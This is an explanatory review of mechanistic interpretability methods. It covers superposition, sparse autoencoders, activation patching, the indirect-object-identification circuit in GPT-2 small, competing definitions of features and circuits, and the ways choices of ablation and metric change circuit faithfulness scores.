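# Comparing results in mechanistic interpretability: definitions, benchmarks, success measures and units of analysis

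## What does mechanistic interpretability try to find out, and how does it test its answers?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts and computations responsible. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody writes down what those numbers compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled binary.

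Researchers disagree about how much the field should attempt. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines the aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) includes any work that tries to describe a model's internals. The field differs more clearly from behavioural testing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as treating the model as a black box and looking only at pairs of inputs and outputs. Two networks could give the same answer to every test prompt and still compute it differently. An account of the internals therefore needs its own evidence, most of which comes from experiments in which researchers change something inside the network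 and measure the effect on its output.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). To predict the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities.

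For each token position the model holds a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as a code for the token and its position. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the rule for one layer is:

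new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Because the layers only add to the stream, researchers can write the final vector as a sum, with one term for each part of the network, and examine each term separately.

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of the information there, and adds the mix to the stream. A head "attends to" a token when it gives it a large weight. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and uses another matrix multiplication to return the result to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron.

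GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, for a total of 144. Researchers write "9.6" for head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. An activation is the value that any of these parts has for a particular input, so activations change from one prompt to the next while the weights stay fixed.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons respond to more than one recognisable thing, so researchers cannot simply label each neuron and then study the connections between them. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they are common in language models.

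The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. (A feature here is a property the network represents internally, though researchers dispute this definition.) A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. A network could give each feature one of those directions. The features would then interfere with one another, because a strong signal along one direction looks like a faint signal along its neighbours. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they seldom occur together and so interfere little.

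*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which one number carries two on/off features by storing the first minus the second. A positive value means the first feature is on, and a negative value means the second is on. Reading the features from the sign fails only when both are on and cancel to zero. If each feature is independently on for one input in a hundred, this happens for one input in ten thousand, and the sign recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear reading never recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are, so a test that uses only linear readings can miss a feature that is present.

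Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity they represented four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% they represented all five as a pentagon. The researchers cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Finding polysemantic neurons does not prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features with perpendicular directions will both excite the same two neurons if the directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, even though the features are not in superposition.

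If features are directions and not neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations from one place in a model as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results. Standard training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of these numbers, which pushes most of them to zero. Each dictionary item is called an SAE latent. To interpret a latent, researchers look for what the passages that activate it most have in common. Finding a common theme does not show that the latent matches a feature of the model, and Barez and colleagues note that dictionary methods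 can return interpretable items even where there is no superposition.

### Ablation and activation patching on one task

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model predicts the next word of a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The natural next word here is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study GPT-2 small. They generated prompts from 15 templates, with randomly chosen names, places and objects.

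Their main measure was the logit difference:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive value means that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a general tendency to predict a name, cancels out. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

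Ablation is the simplest way to find out which parts of the model produce that preference. A researcher runs the model on the prompt, overwrites the output of one component (head 9.9, say), lets the later layers recompute, and checks how far the logit difference falls. The result depends on the replacement value. Zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results and instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Such an average preserves the information that a name stands in a certain place, but removes information about which name it is and about the repetition of one name. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information about repetition, because all of them repeat a name.

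Ablation disturbs everything a component carries. Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from a second input that differs from the first in a chosen respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on a counterfactual input, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is now "John".
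3. Run it on the counterfactual input again, but set one component to the value stored in step 1.

The logit difference, always "Mary" minus "John", then gives the patching effect:

effect = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the counterfactual prompt and 0 in the patched run. Patching that one component restored half the gap between the first two, so its effect is 0.5. Repeating the patched run for each of the 144 heads maps where the relevant information passes.

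Patching can also put counterfactual values into a clean run, which is called noising. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains, noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while putting clean values into a counterfactual run (denoising) tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. If the behaviour needs two heads together, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting either breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss one or both heads.

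The counterfactual input matters just as much, because patching can only find components that process the difference between the two prompts. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes both the indirect object's name and its place in the sentence. Using "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to" instead changes only the name. Ending the prompt with "Alice gave an apple to" removes the repetition the task depends on.

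### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They used path patching, a variant that changes a head's output only along its direct route to one chosen target, which excludes effects that pass through other heads. They arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. A circuit here is a set of components and the connections between them, though other researchers define it differently. By their account, the heads carry out a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

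At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction Heads, with the help of Previous Token Heads, supply the same information by another route. S-Inhibition Heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from both occurrences of "John". The Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to into the output.

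The last two classes fit the algorithm less well. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the right answer, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. The team found Backup Name Mover Heads when it ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying.

To test the circuit's faithfulness, the researchers ablated every attention head outside it. The remaining heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. The researchers left the MLP layers in place during this test. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm to the behaviour, but removing all of them together destroyed it. The circuit therefore explains what the attention heads do with the MLPs in place, but not what the MLPs contribute.

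### Three kinds of claim

The IOI study contains claims that a part matters, that a part represents something, and that a set of parts carries out an algorithm. These three kinds of claim need different evidence.

Ablation and patching directly test whether a part matters. Replacing head 9.9's direct contribution to the logits sharply lowers the logit difference, so the head matters on these prompts. A small effect is weaker evidence that a part doesn't matter. The 5% result would suggest that the Name Mover Heads hardly matter, even though they perform the task in the intact model.

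Claims about representation concern what information a component carries. S-Inhibition Heads might carry the name "John" or the position where "John" first appeared. Ablating the heads would remove both, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. The researchers therefore built inputs in which the name and the position conflicted. Both had an effect, but position had the stronger one. They then patched the heads that feed the S-Inhibition Heads. Values from sentences with an altered position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves, while values from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. This is good evidence that these earlier heads pass on position. An easier test is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the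 information is present, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues note that probes can read many properties of the input even from untrained networks.

The claim that the heads carry out an algorithm is stronger still. Each part must do its assigned step, and the whole should predict behaviour on inputs that weren't used to build the explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested such a prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating the *right* name should lead it to choose the wrong one more often. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. These results match the prediction, but they support duplicate detection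 in general more than the role of any particular head, and the researchers conceded that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

### Where two studies can differ

Two careful studies of this same task and model can reach results that do not match, because each has to make five choices.

Papers define circuits differently. For Wang and colleagues, the nodes of a circuit are components such as attention heads, whereas for Chris Olah and colleagues, writing earlier, in 2020, they are features. Two "IOI circuits" could therefore both be right and have no nodes in common.

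The unit of analysis is the kind of part an explanation refers to, such as layers, heads, neurons or SAE latents. A study of neurons would describe the MLP layers that the IOI circuit leaves out.

There is direct evidence that the choice of intervention can affect which heads are found. Zhang and Nanda searched for the IOI heads again, corrupting the second "John" either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding random noise to its vector. They measured the effect on the probability of the right name. Replacement identified one of the three Name Mover Heads, neither of the two Duplicate Token Heads and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. Noise identified no Name Mover Heads, one Duplicate Token Head and two S-Inhibition Heads. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that don't occur in normal use, and they recommend replacement.

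The choice of metric also affected which heads were found. With the same replacement method, measuring probability identified one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, while measuring the logit difference identified both.

The last choice is the data. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold for the prompts that produced them. Even a model's basic accuracy on a task varies between studies. GPT-2 small reached 79.7% on IOI in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' study. Different prompts may explain part of that gap, and different scoring may too, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank a third word above both.

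## What do researchers mean by a feature and by a circuit?

"Feature" and "circuit" are the two basic terms of mechanistic interpretability, but researchers have not agreed on a definition of either. Two teams can therefore study the same activations and report different numbers of features, or none.

### Senses of "feature"

In their 2022 work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were not fully confident in any of them:

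- A feature is any function of the input. They found this too broad, because "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat".
- A feature is a property of the input that humans can understand. This would exclude properties nobody understands yet, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model discovers before chemists do.
- A feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They worked with this definition, but admitted that it was slightly circular.

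In much of the later work, a feature is something inside the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list four uses of the term in this sense: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an SAE latent and a node in a circuit. They describe the SAE latent as the dominant current usage.

The idea that features are directions is the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong version, as Barez and colleagues state it, an activation is approximately a weighted sum:

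activation ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction that stands for one concept, and each α is the strength of that concept on the current input. Adding more of φ should push the model's behaviour towards the concept, and projecting the activation onto φ should measure how strongly the concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while the weak version covers only some. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version in the success of probes, steering and SAEs, but see too many counterexamples to treat the hypothesis as a universal law. According to Elhage and colleagues, there is reason to expect linear storage because a neuron in the next layer can read a feature in a single step if it is stored as a direction. The hypothesis concerns only how the network stores a feature, so the property that the feature represents can still depend on the input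 in a complicated way.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, set stricter conditions. Their "atoms" are directions that are nearly perpendicular under a specially chosen measure of angle and that together reconstruct the activations, with only a few active at a time. By their measures, neurons reconstruct the activations perfectly, but only 0.5% of neurons pass a test of whether units can be told apart when several are active. SAE latents reconstruct 48.8% of the variance, and 68.2% of them pass the test.

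Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allowed a feature to have several dimensions. To prevent any bundle of unrelated features from counting as one large feature, they asked whether it was irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two groups, *a* and *b*, that meet either of these conditions:

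- **Independence.** p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), so knowing one group reveals nothing about the other. The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
- **Mixture.** The values fall into separate sets, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. An example might be the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own axis and only one axis is active at a time.

Joshi and colleagues' definition is the most flexible. A researcher chooses a featurizer, which maps activations to new coordinates, and any subspace of the new space is a feature. The featurizer could leave the activations unchanged or be the encoder of an SAE. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a feature means anything.

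Other definitions require the network to use the feature. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) define features as characteristics of the input that the network both extracts and uses to form its output. They point out that two kinds of input can lie along separate directions in one layer but have the same effect on the output, because a later layer can map both to the same point. They therefore look for directions in a different set of vectors, computed from how strongly part of the network responds to small changes in its input. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant to its concept.

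### Counting the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues found a case where these definitions disagree. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's reconstruction. Other groups showed the same pattern for the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also has circles for days and months.

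| Sense of "feature" | What the weekday circle counts as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | None | The circle lies in the residual stream, where individual axes have no special role |
| Property humans can understand | One, or seven | "Day of the week" and "is Monday" both qualify |
| Linear direction | Two, or seven | Two axes describe the plane, but seven directions point at the days |
| SAE latent | Usually many | The number depends on the SAE's size and sparsity |
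| Irreducible multi-dimensional feature | One | Neither coordinate makes sense without the other |
| Subspace after a featurizer | One, two or many | The choice of map decides |

Because the circle lies in a plane, two directions are enough to describe it. If Monday is at angle zero and *d* is the number of days after Monday, the coordinates are cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7). Neither coordinate is a sensible property by itself, because the first is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A supporter of the linear hypothesis could instead give each day its own direction and count seven features. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks stored five separate features as a pentagon, so a seven-sided arrangement does not prove that the days form a single feature.

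SAEs don't settle how many features there are. Engels and colleagues explain that if an SAE used only two latents for the circle, both would have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so the SAE is likely to learn many latents that point to different parts of the circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes for a curved structure like this one. In capture, a small fixed group of latents describes the whole curve. In tiling, each latent covers one stretch of it. In dilution, many redundant latents are active at once, some specific to one stretch and others not.

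They tested this on artificial data built from known curved shapes, varying how many latents could be active at a time. Capture was best when about four latents could be active and worse with more or fewer. They found mostly dilution in language models. The number of latents on a circle therefore depends partly on the SAE's settings.

Engels and colleagues count the circle as one feature. Its two coordinates aren't independent, because fixing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Real activations never meet the formal conditions exactly, so they used two graded scores. One is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates under any rotation, and the other is the largest share of points in a narrow band around some line. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the days group ranked 9th on the combined scores, the years group 15th and the months group 28th.

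However, seven isolated points, one for each day of the week, are reducible under a strict reading of the mixture condition. Any two of them lie on a line and so form a one-dimensional part. The case for a single feature is stronger if positions between the days also have meaning.

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved the representation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B with exact clock times. The shifts were in the expected direction but never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

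They then tested whether the model uses these positions. Moving the representation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the model's prediction of an event's time by about a minute at most. An equally large shift out of the plane changed it by one to two hours. When they moved the representation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the model's output showed plateaus, changing little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven discrete states than a continuous ring, but caution that researchers do not yet know what causes such plateaus.

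Even the number of dimensions is approximate. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that in small networks trained on word counts, the months also trace a wave in a third dimension.

If a feature must affect the output, whether something counts as one also depends on the model and the task. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but correctly completes only 8 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", so the circle contributes little to its date arithmetic. Mistral 7B gets 31 right and Llama 3 8B gets 29. In both, Engels and colleagues changed the day's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

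The circle therefore encodes the day, but the model may not do its arithmetic by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. They copied part of the activation from month questions into plain addition prompts. In over 60% of cases the model then gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. The model stores the sum on several other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than a twelve-month year.

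These two results are compatible. Engels and colleagues intervened on the word for the day or month, mainly in early layers, while Feucht and colleagues found the addition at the last token, in layer 18. The model could use the circle to store the day or month it reads, but not to do the addition.

### Senses of "circuit"

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features joined by weights. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, weights combine line detectors into curve detectors. The weights stay the same for every input, so a circuit in this sense describes the network in general.

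Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit is a subgraph of attention heads that describes how the model performs one task. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers in this line of work define a task by a set of prompts and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on those prompts.

Samuel Marks and colleagues, in their 2024 work on sparse feature circuits, also studied tasks but used SAE latents as the nodes. SAEs never rebuild activations perfectly, so the researchers included the part the SAE misses as extra nodes. Attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, also connect latents, but each graph describes the model's computation on a single prompt.

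The month task shows that these descriptions could all be correct without sharing a node. At the level of components, Feucht and colleagues found that the number of months to add reaches the last token at layer 15, that the MLP in layer 18 adds it to the starting month, and that later layers turn the sum into a month. At the level of neurons, the addition involves 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, in groups that each handle one period. A graph of SAE latents might need many nodes just for the circle of months. An attribution graph for "six months after August" would not cover "two months after April".

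### Attribution graphs and their scores

To build an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues first construct a replacement model, in which the original model's MLPs are replaced with transcoders that are easier to interpret. Transcoders are closely related to SAEs, but they use a few active latents to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation from itself. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

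Because the latents predict the MLP outputs imperfectly, the researchers add a correction, called an error node, at every layer and token position for each prompt. Each error node equals the true MLP output minus the predicted one. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The replacement model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and each latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. These contributions are the connections in the graph. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't explain how the errors arise.

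The exact match is no evidence that the explanation is good, because the corrections guarantee it. Two graph scores instead measure how much the graph relies on error nodes:

- The **replacement score** is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes through latents, as opposed to starting at error nodes.
- The **completeness score** is the share of each node's input that comes from tokens or latents, averaged over the nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

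Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and that latent gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score weights the output by 1 and the latent by 0.8, which gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 0.67. It is higher because it gives partial credit for the latent's contribution to the output, even though half of the latent's own input is unexplained.

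A replacement score of 0.87 would measure something different from the IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness. The faithfulness figure comes from ablating heads in the original model and averaging over many prompts. A replacement score is calculated from the connections in the replacement model for one prompt, without ablation.

The two methods also leave different parts of the model unexplained. The IOI circuit shows how some heads steer the attention of others but doesn't explain the MLPs, while an attribution graph breaks down the MLPs but takes the attention weights from the original run. An attribution graph could therefore score highly on an IOI prompt without explaining why the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary", which is a central step in Wang and colleagues' account. Researchers need a separate experiment to check whether the original model uses a path in the graph. For example, they can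 suppress a latent's direction in the original model and see whether later activations change as the graph predicts.

### Whether two networks share a circuit

Whether two networks appear to share a circuit can depend on what researchers choose to compare, even when the task and the networks stay the same. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, showed this with short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. A model is given known facts and a goal, and has to write the next step of the proof. Four tasks need a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. Five tasks combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r" when there is no proof of r. Sheng and Fu varied the names and added irrelevant facts, but kept the rules fixed.

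They trained eight-layer transformers with about 416 million parameters. Some were dense, meaning ordinary networks, and others had between 25% and 90% of their weights held at zero. They extracted three kinds of circuit:

- **The core circuit** contains a small set of attention outputs and MLP neurons that still give the right proof step after ablation of the other candidates.
- **The extended support graph** uses the same approach with a wider range of parts, including those that read from and write to the residual stream and those that determine attention.
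- **The fixed-loss pruning graph** comes from ranking the parts and keeping the fewest that hold the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, at or below a set limit. The main limit was 0.12.

The main comparison was between a dense network and one with 75% of its weights at zero, both after reinforcement learning. For each kind of circuit, the researchers took the ten highest-scoring items from each network and computed the Jaccard index:

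overlap = items in both sets / items in either set

They first compared connections grouped by layer, by the type of part at each end, and by whether those parts also belonged to the circuits for single-rule tasks. On examples that both networks solved, the average overlap was 0.163, or about three shared groups out of ten. Random selection weighted by score gave 0.155, so the overlap was close to chance. They then compared attention heads from the same extracted circuits and found an overlap of 0.666, or about eight heads out of ten.

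The high figure for heads depended on how Sheng and Fu broke ties. They ranked heads by their number of attention-routing connections, and many heads tied. Their original rule chose among tied heads by list order, which is the same for both networks, so it could select the same heads in both even when the scores didn't favour them. When they broke ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028. In a separate analysis, they scored individual weights, which left no ties at the cutoff. The overlap between heads was then 0.006, close to the chance level of 0.005.

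The low overlap doesn't prove that the two networks work differently. When the researchers extracted circuits twice from the same network, the overlap between connection groups was 0.78 to 0.80. But in the network with 75% of its weights at zero, random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, so even the high figure is weak evidence of similarity. For networks at other levels of sparsity, the overlap with the dense network was above chance on solved examples.

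Ablation gave clearer evidence of what particular parts do within one network. In the network with 75% of its weights at zero, Sheng and Fu removed from each combined-rule core circuit the parts that were absent from the matching single-rule circuits. Accuracy on the combined-rule tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. Those parts therefore matter for combining rules in that network, whether or not the dense network has a matching circuit.

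## How well does a circuit account for a behaviour?

Researchers who propose a circuit claim that some parts of a network produce a behaviour and that the rest contribute little. Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and later researchers have adapted these criteria in different ways.

### The three criteria

All three rely on a measure *m*, such as the mean logit difference over a set of prompts. Let N be the full network and C the circuit. To compute m(C), researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and run what remains. N∖K and C∖K are the network and the circuit with a set of components K ablated.

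- **Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit reproduces what the full model does. The gap |m(N) − m(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness** is whether the circuit includes everything that contributes to the behaviour. The gap |m(N∖K) − m(C∖K)| should be small for every set K of the circuit's components.
- **Minimality** is whether the circuit includes nothing superfluous. For every component *v* in the circuit, there should be some set K of other circuit components for which |m(C∖K) − m(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

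A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. Suppose a circuit in GPT-2 small contained the Name Mover Heads but not their backup heads. It could match the intact model's logit difference, because the backups do little while the Name Mover Heads work. But ablating the Name Mover Heads would reduce the full model's logit difference by only 5%, while removing nearly all of the circuit's.

Backup heads are also the reason the definition of minimality includes the set K. Removing one backup head changes almost nothing while the other heads still do the copying, so it looks unnecessary until those heads have been removed. Checking every possible K is rarely feasible, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

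The full network is perfectly faithful and complete, and it fails as an explanation only because it isn't minimal. Larger circuits usually score higher on faithfulness, so some benchmarks combine the scores over a range of circuit sizes.

### Putting faithfulness on a scale

A gap of 0.5 in logit difference may be large for one task and small for another. Researchers therefore often rescale the measure so that the full network scores 1 and an empty circuit, with every component ablated, scores 0:

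f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose m(N) = 4.0, m(∅) = 0.5 and m(C) = 3.3. The score is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80. Another kind of ablation might leave more of the behaviour intact, so that m(∅) = 2.0. If m(C) stayed the same, the score would fall to 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. In practice m(C) would probably change too, because the components outside the circuit would have different replacement values.

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% is m(C) / m(N), without such a baseline. In this example, that ratio would be 0.83 under either ablation, so one circuit could have three different scores.

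The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative if the circuit does worse than the empty circuit, and above 1 if the circuit does better than the full model. A circuit that leaves out the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the right answer, could score above 1.

### Performing well and behaving alike

Whether a score above 1 is good depends on what "faithfulness" means. It can mean that the circuit keeps the model's performance on the task, or that it matches the model's behaviour, including its errors. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) separates the two and uses "faithfulness" only for the second. If a model gets three prompts in a hundred wrong and a circuit gets all hundred right, the circuit performs better than the model but explains none of its mistakes.

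Averages can hide the difference. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 2, and the circuit's are 2 and 6. Both average 4, so the circuit gets a perfect score of 1 even though it is off by 4 on each prompt. To measure behaviour more directly, researchers can average the gap on each prompt or use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Here *p* is the probability the full model assigns to a token, *q* is the probability the circuit assigns to it, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

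### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers make when they use ablation to test a circuit:

- the size of the parts, such as heads or neurons;
- whether to replace a component's output everywhere, along a single connection to another component (an edge), or along a whole path;
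- the replacement value;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a counterfactual one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

Among the seven published studies they compared, no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had specified connections (edges) between heads, but tested faithfulness by ablating whole heads. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. Replacing activations with values from another prompt, known as resampling, tended to give lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ignoring the circuit's token positions also lowered scores. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Miller and colleagues were most concerned that the combination closest to the original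 hypothesis, with edges ablated at specific positions, had a median well above 100%.

The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio. Taking a ratio for each prompt and averaging those gave much higher scores. For example, suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 85%, but the average of the two ratios (75% and 500%) is 288%. The per-prompt scores for the IOI circuit included outliers of tens of thousands of per cent. Some of this spread comes from dividing by numbers close to zero, but the spread also means that a good average is weak evidence of how well the circuit matches the model on any single prompt.

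A test of factual recall shows how replacement activations can bias the model's answer. Pythia 2.8B had to choose which of three sports an athlete plays. When all its activations were replaced with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When the replacements came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because those activations carried the wrong answer. The proposed circuit also scored 0% under this ablation. The researchers who proposed it wanted to locate where recall happens, not to find a full circuit, so this score doesn't refute their work.

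Miller and colleagues also found a case where the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. They used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the algorithm is known. One model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its edges carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the edge. Three automated search methods recovered the circuit perfectly when the researchers defined the correct circuit by resampling, but not when they defined it by zero ablation.

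Both definitions are valid. Zero ablation of an IOI circuit also tests how the model decides to output a name at all, while replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences leaves that decision in place. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the ablation used.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A score of 0.80 also doesn't show whether an arbitrary circuit of the same size would do just as well. Shi and colleagues used statistical tests to answer this kind of question for six circuits. Two were Tracr circuits, and the other four came from trained transformers: the IOI circuit and circuits for repeating an earlier sequence (Induction), completing "the war lasted from 1973 to 19" with a later year (Greater-Than), and predicting the next variable name in a Python function's documentation (Docstring).

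They began with three strict tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on 40–60% of inputs. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is still statistically related to the full model's. In the minimality test, removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. The researchers created irrelevant edges by adding random paths to the circuit, and required each real edge to matter more than 90% of the added ones.

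| Circuit | Equivalence | Share of inputs on which the circuit beats the model | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | Pass | Same performance by construction | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | 3% | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | 24% | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | 7% | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | 10% | Fail | Unclear |

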